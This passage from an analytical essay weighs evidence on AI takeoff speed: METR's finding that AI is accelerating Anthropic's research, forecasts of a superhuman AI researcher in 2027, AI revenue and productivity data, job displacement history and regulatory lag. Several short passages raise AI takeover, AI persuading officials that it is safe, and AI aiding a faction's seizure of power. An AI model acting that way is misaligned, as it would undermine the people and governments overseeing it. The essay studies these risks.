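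Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by released models alone, progress could seem to have jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and continued at its old rate before and after. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because they continue a steeper trend. The feedback loop would produce a steeper trend, but other causes could too.

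METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once one counts growth in the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy them more computers, and some of the extra progress then comes from those computers. By Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experimental compute both grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%. The argument rests partly on Anthropic's incentives, but steady growth in training compute doesn't rule out growth in experimental compute as a cause.

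Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of particular bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate *r*. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

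Anthropic was more cautious in public, reporting in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document Anthropic called a speed-up of more than two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

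### Why researchers must speed up more than progress does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before, but that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a METR note giving his own view, Kwa (2026) estimated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, eight times as much code would make them about √8, or 2.8, times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require researchers to be 3.5 times as productive.

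Kwa's estimate falls to about two if AI uses nearly twice as many lines of code as a person for the same task, as an earlier METR trial roughly suggested. Programmers in that trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They were less experienced with AI than Anthropic's staff, but the result is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

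Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a much higher figure from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has three steps:

- Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. Since training compute did not speed up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
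- Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, labour must increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, she guesses that researchers are working about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

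Kwa's figure of 3.5 is lower mainly because he asks what would double the pace of research, while Cotra asks what would double the growth of capability if training compute kept growing at its old rate. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

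These calculations suggest that AI already helps researchers a lot, but that progress responds weakly to that help. Suppose algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress. Doubling the overall pace of progress then requires algorithms to improve three times as fast and researchers to work nine times as fast. Quadrupling it requires algorithms to improve seven times as fast and researchers to work 49 times as fast, even before new ideas become harder to find.

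### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, meaning that each improvement in AI speeds up researchers enough to bring the next improvement sooner. In a simplified example, research starts at twice its old pace, so what used to be a year's worth of progress takes six months. If the pace then doubles with every further year's worth, ten years' worth takes just under a year. If the pace rises by only 20% each time, ten years' worth takes two and a half years, and if it doesn't rise at all, ten years' worth takes five years.

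Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid takeoff. All of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

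They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |
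| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but nearly all the methods rely on recent data from one company, so they are far from independent. The full model's date moves later when the forecasters require its runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. In August the same group had reported that its forecasts had barely changed, and even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. If the model was that wrong over three months, its forecasts for the following year should have wide error bars.

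In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He also reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that even Christiano, who set out the case for gradual progress, predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Takeoff would be fast by Christiano's doubling test if AI began to double world output annually in 2027.

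### What could hold the loop back

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Models already score close to the maximum on the benchmarks behind METR's estimate, and those benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. METR warned that it was uncertain how the results relate to broader real-world ability. Its tests found models weaker on open-ended tasks. If choosing good research directions is more like those tasks, the need for people to do it could continue to limit the loop after AI had taken over nearly all the programming.

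METR also saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next twelve months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant partly for this reason. But METR was not confident about it, and outsiders can't check the analysis because of the redactions.

Davidson thinks the assessment made an explosion more likely but didn't settle the question. He now thinks that better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed, and that research effort improves AI a little more. He changed his mind least about the second stage of the loop, where research labour also needs computing power. Progress at Anthropic sped up although training compute did not, so extra labour clearly helps to some extent. He still considers a limit at several times today's pace plausible, and the speed-up so far is not evidence against it. Some algorithms may also work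 only in much larger models, and AI researchers could not discover those by running small experiments faster.

More computers would raise such a limit. Kwa notes that AI companies' computing power is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even if labour stayed the same. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast.

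### Software, factories and customers

The speed of takeoff depends heavily on where those extra computers come from. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a loop that runs on software alone and could produce vastly superhuman AI within months. Physical technology would hardly improve during those months, so most people would see little change until the process was nearly over. In her slower scenario, the loop accelerates only after AI and robots automate everything that goes into making AI, including the chips and the factories. Each round then includes building and equipping facilities, and people outside the AI companies would see new physical technology before AI could do all of a scientist's work.

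A software explosion would be a jump in capability, but customers would gain from it only once they could use the result. In 2023 Davidson expected deployment to be much slower than the takeoff in capability, which he expected to take three years. He thought AI would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing 95%, assuming it did what people intended. He expected workers and companies that stood to lose from deployment to resist it, and people to be cautious about handing over important decisions.

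AI companies may also delay AI's value themselves. A computer running experiments can't serve customers at the same time, and a company that expects much better AI within months has less reason to turn its current model into a polished product. Davidson thought companies might hold back until the loop had ended and then deploy superhuman AI very suddenly. Such an AI might also help them overcome regulatory barriers, for example by persuading officials that it was safe.

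Faster research also makes each upgrade larger for customers who rarely upgrade. A firm that replaces its AI every two years used to gain two years' worth of progress each time. At Anthropic's current pace, it would gain what used to take about four years, and if research went ten times as fast as before, it would gain what used to take twenty. Most of the value would then reach that firm on the day it replaced its old system, even if AI improved smoothly.

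## How much value has arrived so far, and how to measure it

In the third quarter of 2026, the two leading AI companies took in about $27 billion between them, five times as much as a year earlier. This spending is evidence against the view that nearly all of AI's value is still to come. Surveys of firms and workers show much smaller effects, and output statistics show hardly any. The results differ partly because revenue figures appear within weeks while surveys take months, and partly because each measure counts different things.

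### What customers pay

Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with American regulators on 2 November, shortly before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the main results. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so its figures come from people who described them to reporters, as in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

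| Revenue | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| OpenAI | About $3.8 billion | About $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Both | About $5.2 billion | About $18.3 billion | $27 billion |

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), Anthropic's revenue includes sales that its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. This difference makes their revenues only roughly comparable, but it doesn't affect how fast each has grown.

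Revenue can overstate or understate value. A firm that pays $1 million for AI adds $1 million to revenue whether it saves $10 million or gains nothing. Lower prices reduce revenue while making customers better off. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Investors also cover part of the cost of AI services. OpenAI, for example, had an operating loss of more than $10 billion in the third quarter. Its customers do benefit, but the gain to society is smaller after subtracting the cost of providing the service.

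Sacra, which analyses companies' finances, reports that 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September came from 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000. About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. Customers who were already buying a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold. This looks like firms starting small and then using AI for more tasks, as the stepwise view predicts, although a firm that suddenly reorganised around AI would produce the same figure.

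Growth has not been steady. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped. People inside the company said customers were not increasing their spending. Annualised revenue is also an imprecise measure, because OpenAI calculates it partly by projecting how much customers will use its products. Earlier press reports were about $20 billion too high, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

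At the third-quarter rate, the two companies have combined sales of $108 billion a year. That is about 0.09% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. Including other developers, such as Google and the Chinese companies, would raise the share, but it would still be very small.

### What firms and workers notice

Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and their co-authors surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. More than 80% of firms said AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

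An executive may not notice a gain of half a per cent, or know what employees do with a chatbot, so some of those answers may miss small effects. The survey also came out in February, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since the first quarter of 2026, so a survey taken now might find larger effects.

Asking workers directly gives a somewhat higher figure. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that in August 2025 generative AI was saving American workers 1.6% of working hours, or about 38 minutes in a 40-hour week. They estimated that this could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But the workers reported these savings themselves, and the programmers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Saved time also has to be used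 to produce something before it adds to output.

Even if the whole 1.3% is real, it comes to less than half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate is therefore compatible with Carollo and colleagues' finding that AI's effect on American productivity growth still appears small.

The gains may also be very uneven. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use the best models profitably, such as chip design and finance. (This is Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, not the podcaster.) In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), a later article, they add that the best model is already not worth its price for many tasks. If they are right, surveys that weight estate agents and chip designers equally will continue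 to show muted effects for some time, even while total value rises quickly.

### Work that almost meets the standard

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own tasks in February, and AI failed at all of them. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. No model met Epoch's employee standard on any task, but two Claude models met the contractor standard for analysing a data centre.

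The value of a near miss depends on which requirements it misses. Suppose a piece of research takes an employee ten hours, and reviewing an AI's draft takes two. If the draft misses 18% of the requirements and those account for 18% of the work, the employee finishes in 3.8 hours and saves 6.2. If the missing parts are difficult and take seven hours, the employee saves one hour. If they take more than eight, the employee would have finished sooner without the draft.

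Epoch's results suggest that the missing parts are often the hard ones. Hong and colleagues warn that models may have earned their scores on the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In November they also tended to rely on their first attempt, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a problem for firms that hope to replace human checking with AI reviewers.

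An AI that matches a contractor can be worth more than one that scores 82% on an employee's task. Epoch already has to check contractors' work, so an AI that does equally good work needs no extra checking and saves Epoch the contractor's fee minus the price of the AI. How good an AI has to be therefore depends on whom it replaces, and firms may get value first from work they used to outsource.

Even if AI fully succeeded at these tasks, much of the economy would be unaffected. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. But he adds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

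### Rewriting large programs

AI has saved far more labour in rewriting software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Engineer's Codex recounts in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team's support. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

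If such a team had eight people who each cost $250,000 a year, a year's work would have cost $2 million. The AI bill would be 6% of that, and the lead engineer's time would add perhaps $75,000. The saving is uncertain because one engineer estimated what the job would have taken without AI, but it would still be large if he overestimated by half.

Rewriting an existing program suits AI unusually well. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, so programmers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. Epoch's research tasks have no old version to compare with, so someone has to judge whether the answer is good. If the difficulty of checking AI's work largely determines when AI becomes valuable, we would expect this contrast between Epoch's results and the rewrites.

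A software rewrite done by AI is probably worth less than the labour it replaces would have cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes some of the company's own software migrations as "otherwise-infeasible". Suppose a company would gain $500,000 from a rewrite that used to cost $2 million, so it would never have paid for one. If AI cuts the cost to $200,000, the company gains $300,000, not the $1.8 million reduction in cost. Because the new program does the same things as the old one, customers may see no difference, and output statistics may show the gain only slowly, as maintenance becomes cheaper.

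### How the predictions have done

Christiano's central claim, that imperfect AI would be valuable well before it could replace people, has held up. AI earns more than $100 billion a year, and nobody has built Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker. But Christiano underestimated the speed. In 2021 he guessed that Codex's value would double annually from less than $10 million, which would have made it worth at most about $320 million a year by 2026. Anthropic alone now takes in that much in less than two days, though not all from programming.

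Christiano had also pointed out that nobody had seen an AI prototype leap from nothing to earning $100 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue has risen from $5.6 billion to $68 billion in twelve months. That rise was very steep, but it began from an existing business and continued over several models, so it is closer to Christiano's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

The record gives less support to the view that models short of a drop-in worker bring in little. Aschenbrenner could answer that the big jump still lies ahead, and the firm survey partly supports him, since most firms had yet to see any effect. The survey also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion. But established customers increased their spending ninefold within a year, far faster than factory owners adopted electric motors, and slow diffusion doesn't easily explain that increase.

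Economic growth so far looks ordinary, as Yudkowsky expected it to until very late in AI development. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expected ordinary growth at this stage, and Christiano did not expect world output to double until AI was much stronger, so GDP is still little evidence for any one of these views over the others.

### Why productivity figures lag behind

A new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt explain in *The Economics of Growth* that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly restructuring, and that such a technology may reduce output at first.

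Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year, for a total of $10 million. The firm takes ten of them off their usual work to reorganise it around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Two years later the reorganisation is complete, the ten return to their usual work, and output is $12 million. The statistics first show a fall of 10% and then a rise of 33%, although the firm has become 20% more productive. The reorganisation was a kind of investment, but national accounts mostly don't count it as one. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

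Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to GDP at once, whether or not anyone later benefits from the computers inside. Early in an AI boom, GDP can therefore overstate what AI has achieved while productivity figures understate it.

Neither figure includes what people gain from AI without paying. If someone stops paying a tutor $200 a month and uses a free chatbot instead, that $200 disappears from GDP unless they spend it on something else. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure such gains by asking Americans how much money they would need to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Across about 82 million users, that comes to $97 billion for 2024, far more than those users paid. People may answer such questions carelessly, but even a quarter of that amount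 would be a large benefit missing from GDP.

### Whether GDP is the right yardstick

Kokotajlo has a different objection to GDP, because he expects the point of no return to come before growth speeds up. Certain AI abilities would raise growth after some delay, and certain abilities would bring the point of no return after some delay. For GDP to be a good warning, the two sets of abilities would have to arrive at about the same time and the delays would have to be similar. He sees no good reason to expect this, and describes several ways in which growth could come second:

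- An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be worth the price to a political faction that wants power.
- Raising world output means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Taking over a government might be quicker.
- Rival states might keep their best AI for themselves, so the economy would hardly benefit from it.
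- AI-written persuasion might damage public debate so badly that governments could no longer agree on how to control AI.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and the peoples they conquered could do little to reverse the conquest. World output did not begin to grow much faster until around 1850. Critics replied that growth in the leading countries had picked up before then. Britain's population, for example, grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, and came to think that the precedent supports his argument less than he had believed.

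Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first. According to Kokotajlo, this is because he thinks AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies can deploy a system widely in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Personal agents spread within weeks, which is some evidence for this. As a measure, output also has the advantage of combining AI's effects across the whole economy.

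Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow if, before the point of no return, warning accidents happen, people understand the risk, and AI has already made the world strange, with many different AI systems and no single group in control. These conditions better reflect the concerns of people worried about AI, but two observers could easily disagree about whether the world had met them. When a reader suggested the share prices of AI companies as a measure, Kokotajlo called them significantly better than GDP, though still not great. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so they can rise years before output does. In November investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if they expect much larger earnings later. But share prices don't account for harm to people who don't own shares.

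### Whether the doubling test can still be passed

By Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. The sooner the one-year doubling begins, the more of the four years before it have already passed, with output growing about 3% a year. Output would then have to grow faster in the remaining years to double in time.

| First one-year doubling begins at the end of | Growth needed every year from 2027 until then |
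|---|---|
| 2027 | 83% |
| 2028 | 37% |
| 2029 | 25% |
| 2030 | 19% |

Hardly anyone expects growth of 25% or more in 2027. So if the first one-year doubling begins before 2030, the takeoff will probably count as fast, even if AI has been useful to customers for years by then.

Growth would probably take time to reach its new rate. If the growth rate doubled every year, from 3% in 2026 to 6%, 12%, 24% and 48%, world output would rise by 118% in the four years to the end of 2030. The first one-year doubling of output would begin in January 2031, so the takeoff would barely count as slow. If the growth rate tripled every year, the first one-year doubling would begin in early 2029, when output was about 60% higher than four years earlier, and the takeoff would count as fast.

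Christiano's companion condition, that output doubles over eight years before the first two-year doubling begins, is even harder to meet. On the path where growth doubles every year, the first two-year doubling begins in early 2029, when output would be less than 50% above its level eight years earlier. A takeoff that starts from today's growth can therefore meet the four-year condition but not the eight-year one.

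Revenue gives another way to extend the present trend. In the simple model that adds AI output to human output, takeoff is fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI has just grown fivefold in a year. If that revenue measured AI's output and kept growing at the same rate, AI would produce a third as much as people in about three and a half years. The first one-year doubling of world output would begin around 2030, after a rise of only about half over the previous four years. If AI's true output is ten times its revenue, the doubling would begin 17 months earlier, but takeoff would still be fast.

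AI's output may not keep growing fivefold a year, as OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn shows. The model also leaves out AI's gains to people's own productivity. If AI's output grew only 2.5-fold a year, the takeoff would be slow even without those gains, but the first one-year doubling would not begin until about 2035.

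## How much time workers and institutions have to adapt

If AI's output grows more slowly, the first one-year doubling of world output could come several years later. Those years could matter a great deal to workers, because a profession can shrink without anyone losing a job if it shrinks no faster than people leave it.

### Shrinking without layoffs

Suppose a profession has 100 members. Three retire or leave each year, and employers normally hire three newcomers to replace them. AI then cuts demand for the profession's work by 20%.

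| Time the fall takes | Members who leave | Members laid off or moved | Newcomers hired | Newcomers hired without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 years | 15 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 years | 30 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 years | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

Suppose AI reduces the number of workers needed in an occupation from 100 to 80, and 3 workers leave each year without being replaced. Departures would cover the whole reduction over ten years but only 6 jobs over two years, so employers would then have to lay off the other 14 workers or move them to different work. Employers could avoid layoffs if the reduction took about seven years or more. A 40% reduction would have to take more than thirteen years.

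A slow decline still hurts people who want to join the profession. In the ten-year case no member loses a job, but two-thirds of the openings disappear.

The example also assumes that people keep leaving at the same rate. Some leave for other professions, which becomes harder if those professions are shrinking too. If only two people left each year, departures would take ten years instead of seven to absorb a 20% fall.

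### Telephone operators

AT&T took six decades to replace its telephone operators nationwide, but in most small cities the change came all at once. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced what happened to the operators between 1920 and 1940. They linked women's census records ten years apart, using family trees to follow those who changed their names at marriage. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial telephones with similar working women nearby and with operators in cities that had not switched.

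When a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators immediately fell by 50–80%. Older operators suffered most. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than their peers in other cities. Operators of all ages who still worked were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the switch.

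Young women who entered the labour market after the switch did much better. They took jobs as typists, secretaries and waitresses, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in their employment rate. The estimate is too imprecise to firmly rule out a fall as large as the number of operator jobs lost. But much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for newly available workers.

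Operators also had some advantages that office workers may lack. Their job made up only about 2% of young women's employment, so the rest of the economy could absorb them fairly easily. Neighbouring cities also switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later, some in other cities. A new AI model usually goes on sale everywhere on the same day, so office workers can't avoid it by moving to a nearby city.

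### Factory workers and Chinese imports

Competition from China eliminated about 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs in the United States between 2000 and 2007, according to Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*. That was about a quarter of the manufacturing jobs the country lost in those years. These losses were a small share of American employment, but they were concentrated in towns that made furniture, textiles and electronics.

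Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found in *Places versus people* that the affected areas recovered but their workers, on average, did not. By 2013 these areas had gained enough jobs outside manufacturing to replace those they had lost. Most of these jobs went to other people, including young adults, women and immigrants, and many paid poorly. The people who had worked in manufacturing there in 2000 still earned less in 2019 than similar workers elsewhere. They had also become less likely to move away, whereas economists had expected workers to move to other industries and regions, which would have spread the damage thinly.

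The best-paid third of these workers had almost caught up by 2019. The lowest-paid third had become much less likely to work at all.

Much of the decline in manufacturing employment came through attrition, as in the example of the shrinking profession. Fewer young people entered manufacturing, which accounted for 56% of the decline from 2000 to 2019. Most existing workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their pay grew more slowly. So even when a decline is gradual enough for workers to avoid layoffs, it can hold down their pay for two decades.

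### What a layoff costs

People who lose their jobs in mass layoffs tend to earn less for the rest of their careers. In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms were still earning about 25% less several years later.

The loss is larger when many other people are also looking for work. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that American men who lost steady jobs in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over their careers if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%.

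This makes a fast decline costly in two ways. If demand for the 100-member profession falls over five years while unemployment is low, five people lose 1.4 years' earnings each, or 7 years' earnings in total. If it falls over two years while unemployment is high, 14 people lose 2.8 years' earnings each, or 39 in total. The total loss is more than five times as large, although the decline is only two and a half times as fast. One profession couldn't push national unemployment above 8% by itself, but AI that affected many professions at once might.

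### The missing jobs of 2026

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing at their 2005 to 2019 rate. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes this figure from a November report by RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI, and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job postings and résumés. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from workers who were never hired, rather than from layoffs.

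A fall of 700,000 jobs in about three and a half years is 0.6% a year. If 3% of white-collar workers leave each year, employers can cut staff at that rate without dismissing anyone, but they would hire a fifth fewer people than if they kept employment steady.

The 1.5 million is less certain than the 700,000 because it depends on extending the old trend. If we assume annual growth in white-collar employment would have been a quarter of a percentage point lower after 2019, the gap shrinks by about 600,000.

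It is also hard to tell how much of the gap AI caused. The researchers name high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing supports these explanations, since the decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, before many firms could have reorganised their work around it. Most firms in the *Firm Data on AI* survey had also seen no effect on employment. AI may therefore have done little to start the decline, but it could be part of why hiring hasn't recovered.

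Entry-level hiring gives somewhat better evidence. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms directly, using data on nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to integrate AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept rising.

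Higher interest rates can't explain that difference if they affected all firms equally. But rising rates hurt young technology companies more than most, because those companies depend on borrowed or invested money. Firms that adopt AI early may also be the ones that hired too many people during the pandemic.

Counting junior jobs may also miss a change in what employers expect. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'* that the consulting firm PwC found many entry-level jobs still exist but now require skills that beginners don't have. If AI does the routine work through which juniors used to learn, employers may still advertise jobs as "entry-level" but expect several years' experience.

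Economists at the bank RBC think it is too early to blame a structural break on AI. They point out that computers and the internet raised productivity growth above 3% a year when they spread, while the latest quarterly American figure was an annual rate of 0.8%. This is weak evidence against an effect of AI on hiring, because one quarter's figure is noisy and firms can cut hiring in expectation of future gains. RBC also finds that employment has fallen furthest below trend in finance, insurance and information services. Those industries use AI heavily, but they are also very sensitive to interest rates.

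New graduates would be hurt most by slower white-collar hiring. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that 63% of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, management, business and financial occupations, compared with 17% of people their age without a degree. If interest rates fall and employers still don't hire for these occupations, AI will become a much more convincing explanation for the slowdown.

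### How long governments take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. Its draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which now handle work ranging from legal research to programming, so lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. As The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules only on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

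At the pace measured in METR's recent tests, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow a hundredfold in the two years between when a law enters into force and when it is enforced.

Lawmakers can allow for this by writing rules that regulators can adjust. The AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law.

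The American government has moved faster by asking companies for promises. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI, on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, about four months after the signing.

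The accord is voluntary, whereas the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales. Both the accord and the Commission's rules concern the safety of AI models, and neither helps people who lose their jobs.

Governments can pass laws quickly in an obvious emergency. In March 2020, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, the US Congress passed a relief law that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. A sudden loss of office jobs might bring a similar response, but 60,000 fewer openings for graduates each year probably would not.

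### Forty years of warning

The history of American aid for people displaced by trade shows that a long warning may not be enough to help workers adapt. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), President Kennedy's government created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 because it expected freer trade to put some people out of work. The programme offered income support and free training, but to qualify, workers had to prove that trade agreements had increased imports and that those imports were the main cause of their job loss. In more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received.

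Congress later loosened the rules, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. Then the Reagan administration became stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years.

When Chinese imports surged after 2001, the United States already had an almost forty-year-old programme to help workers who lost their jobs to imports. Chinese competition may have eliminated as many as 2 million jobs, but from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Workers who qualified often waited months or years for help. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

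Equitable Growth blames much of this on officials who worried more about helping the wrong people than about missing the right ones. Politicians also used the programme to bargain for votes on tariffs, so its funding and rules changed whenever trade policy did.

Proving the cause of a job loss would be even harder with AI than with imports. A furniture worker could at least point to imported furniture. An accountant whose firm stopped hiring would have to show that the reason was AI and not interest rates, and economists with data on millions of workers can't yet separate the two effects.

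### Whether gradual release lets society learn

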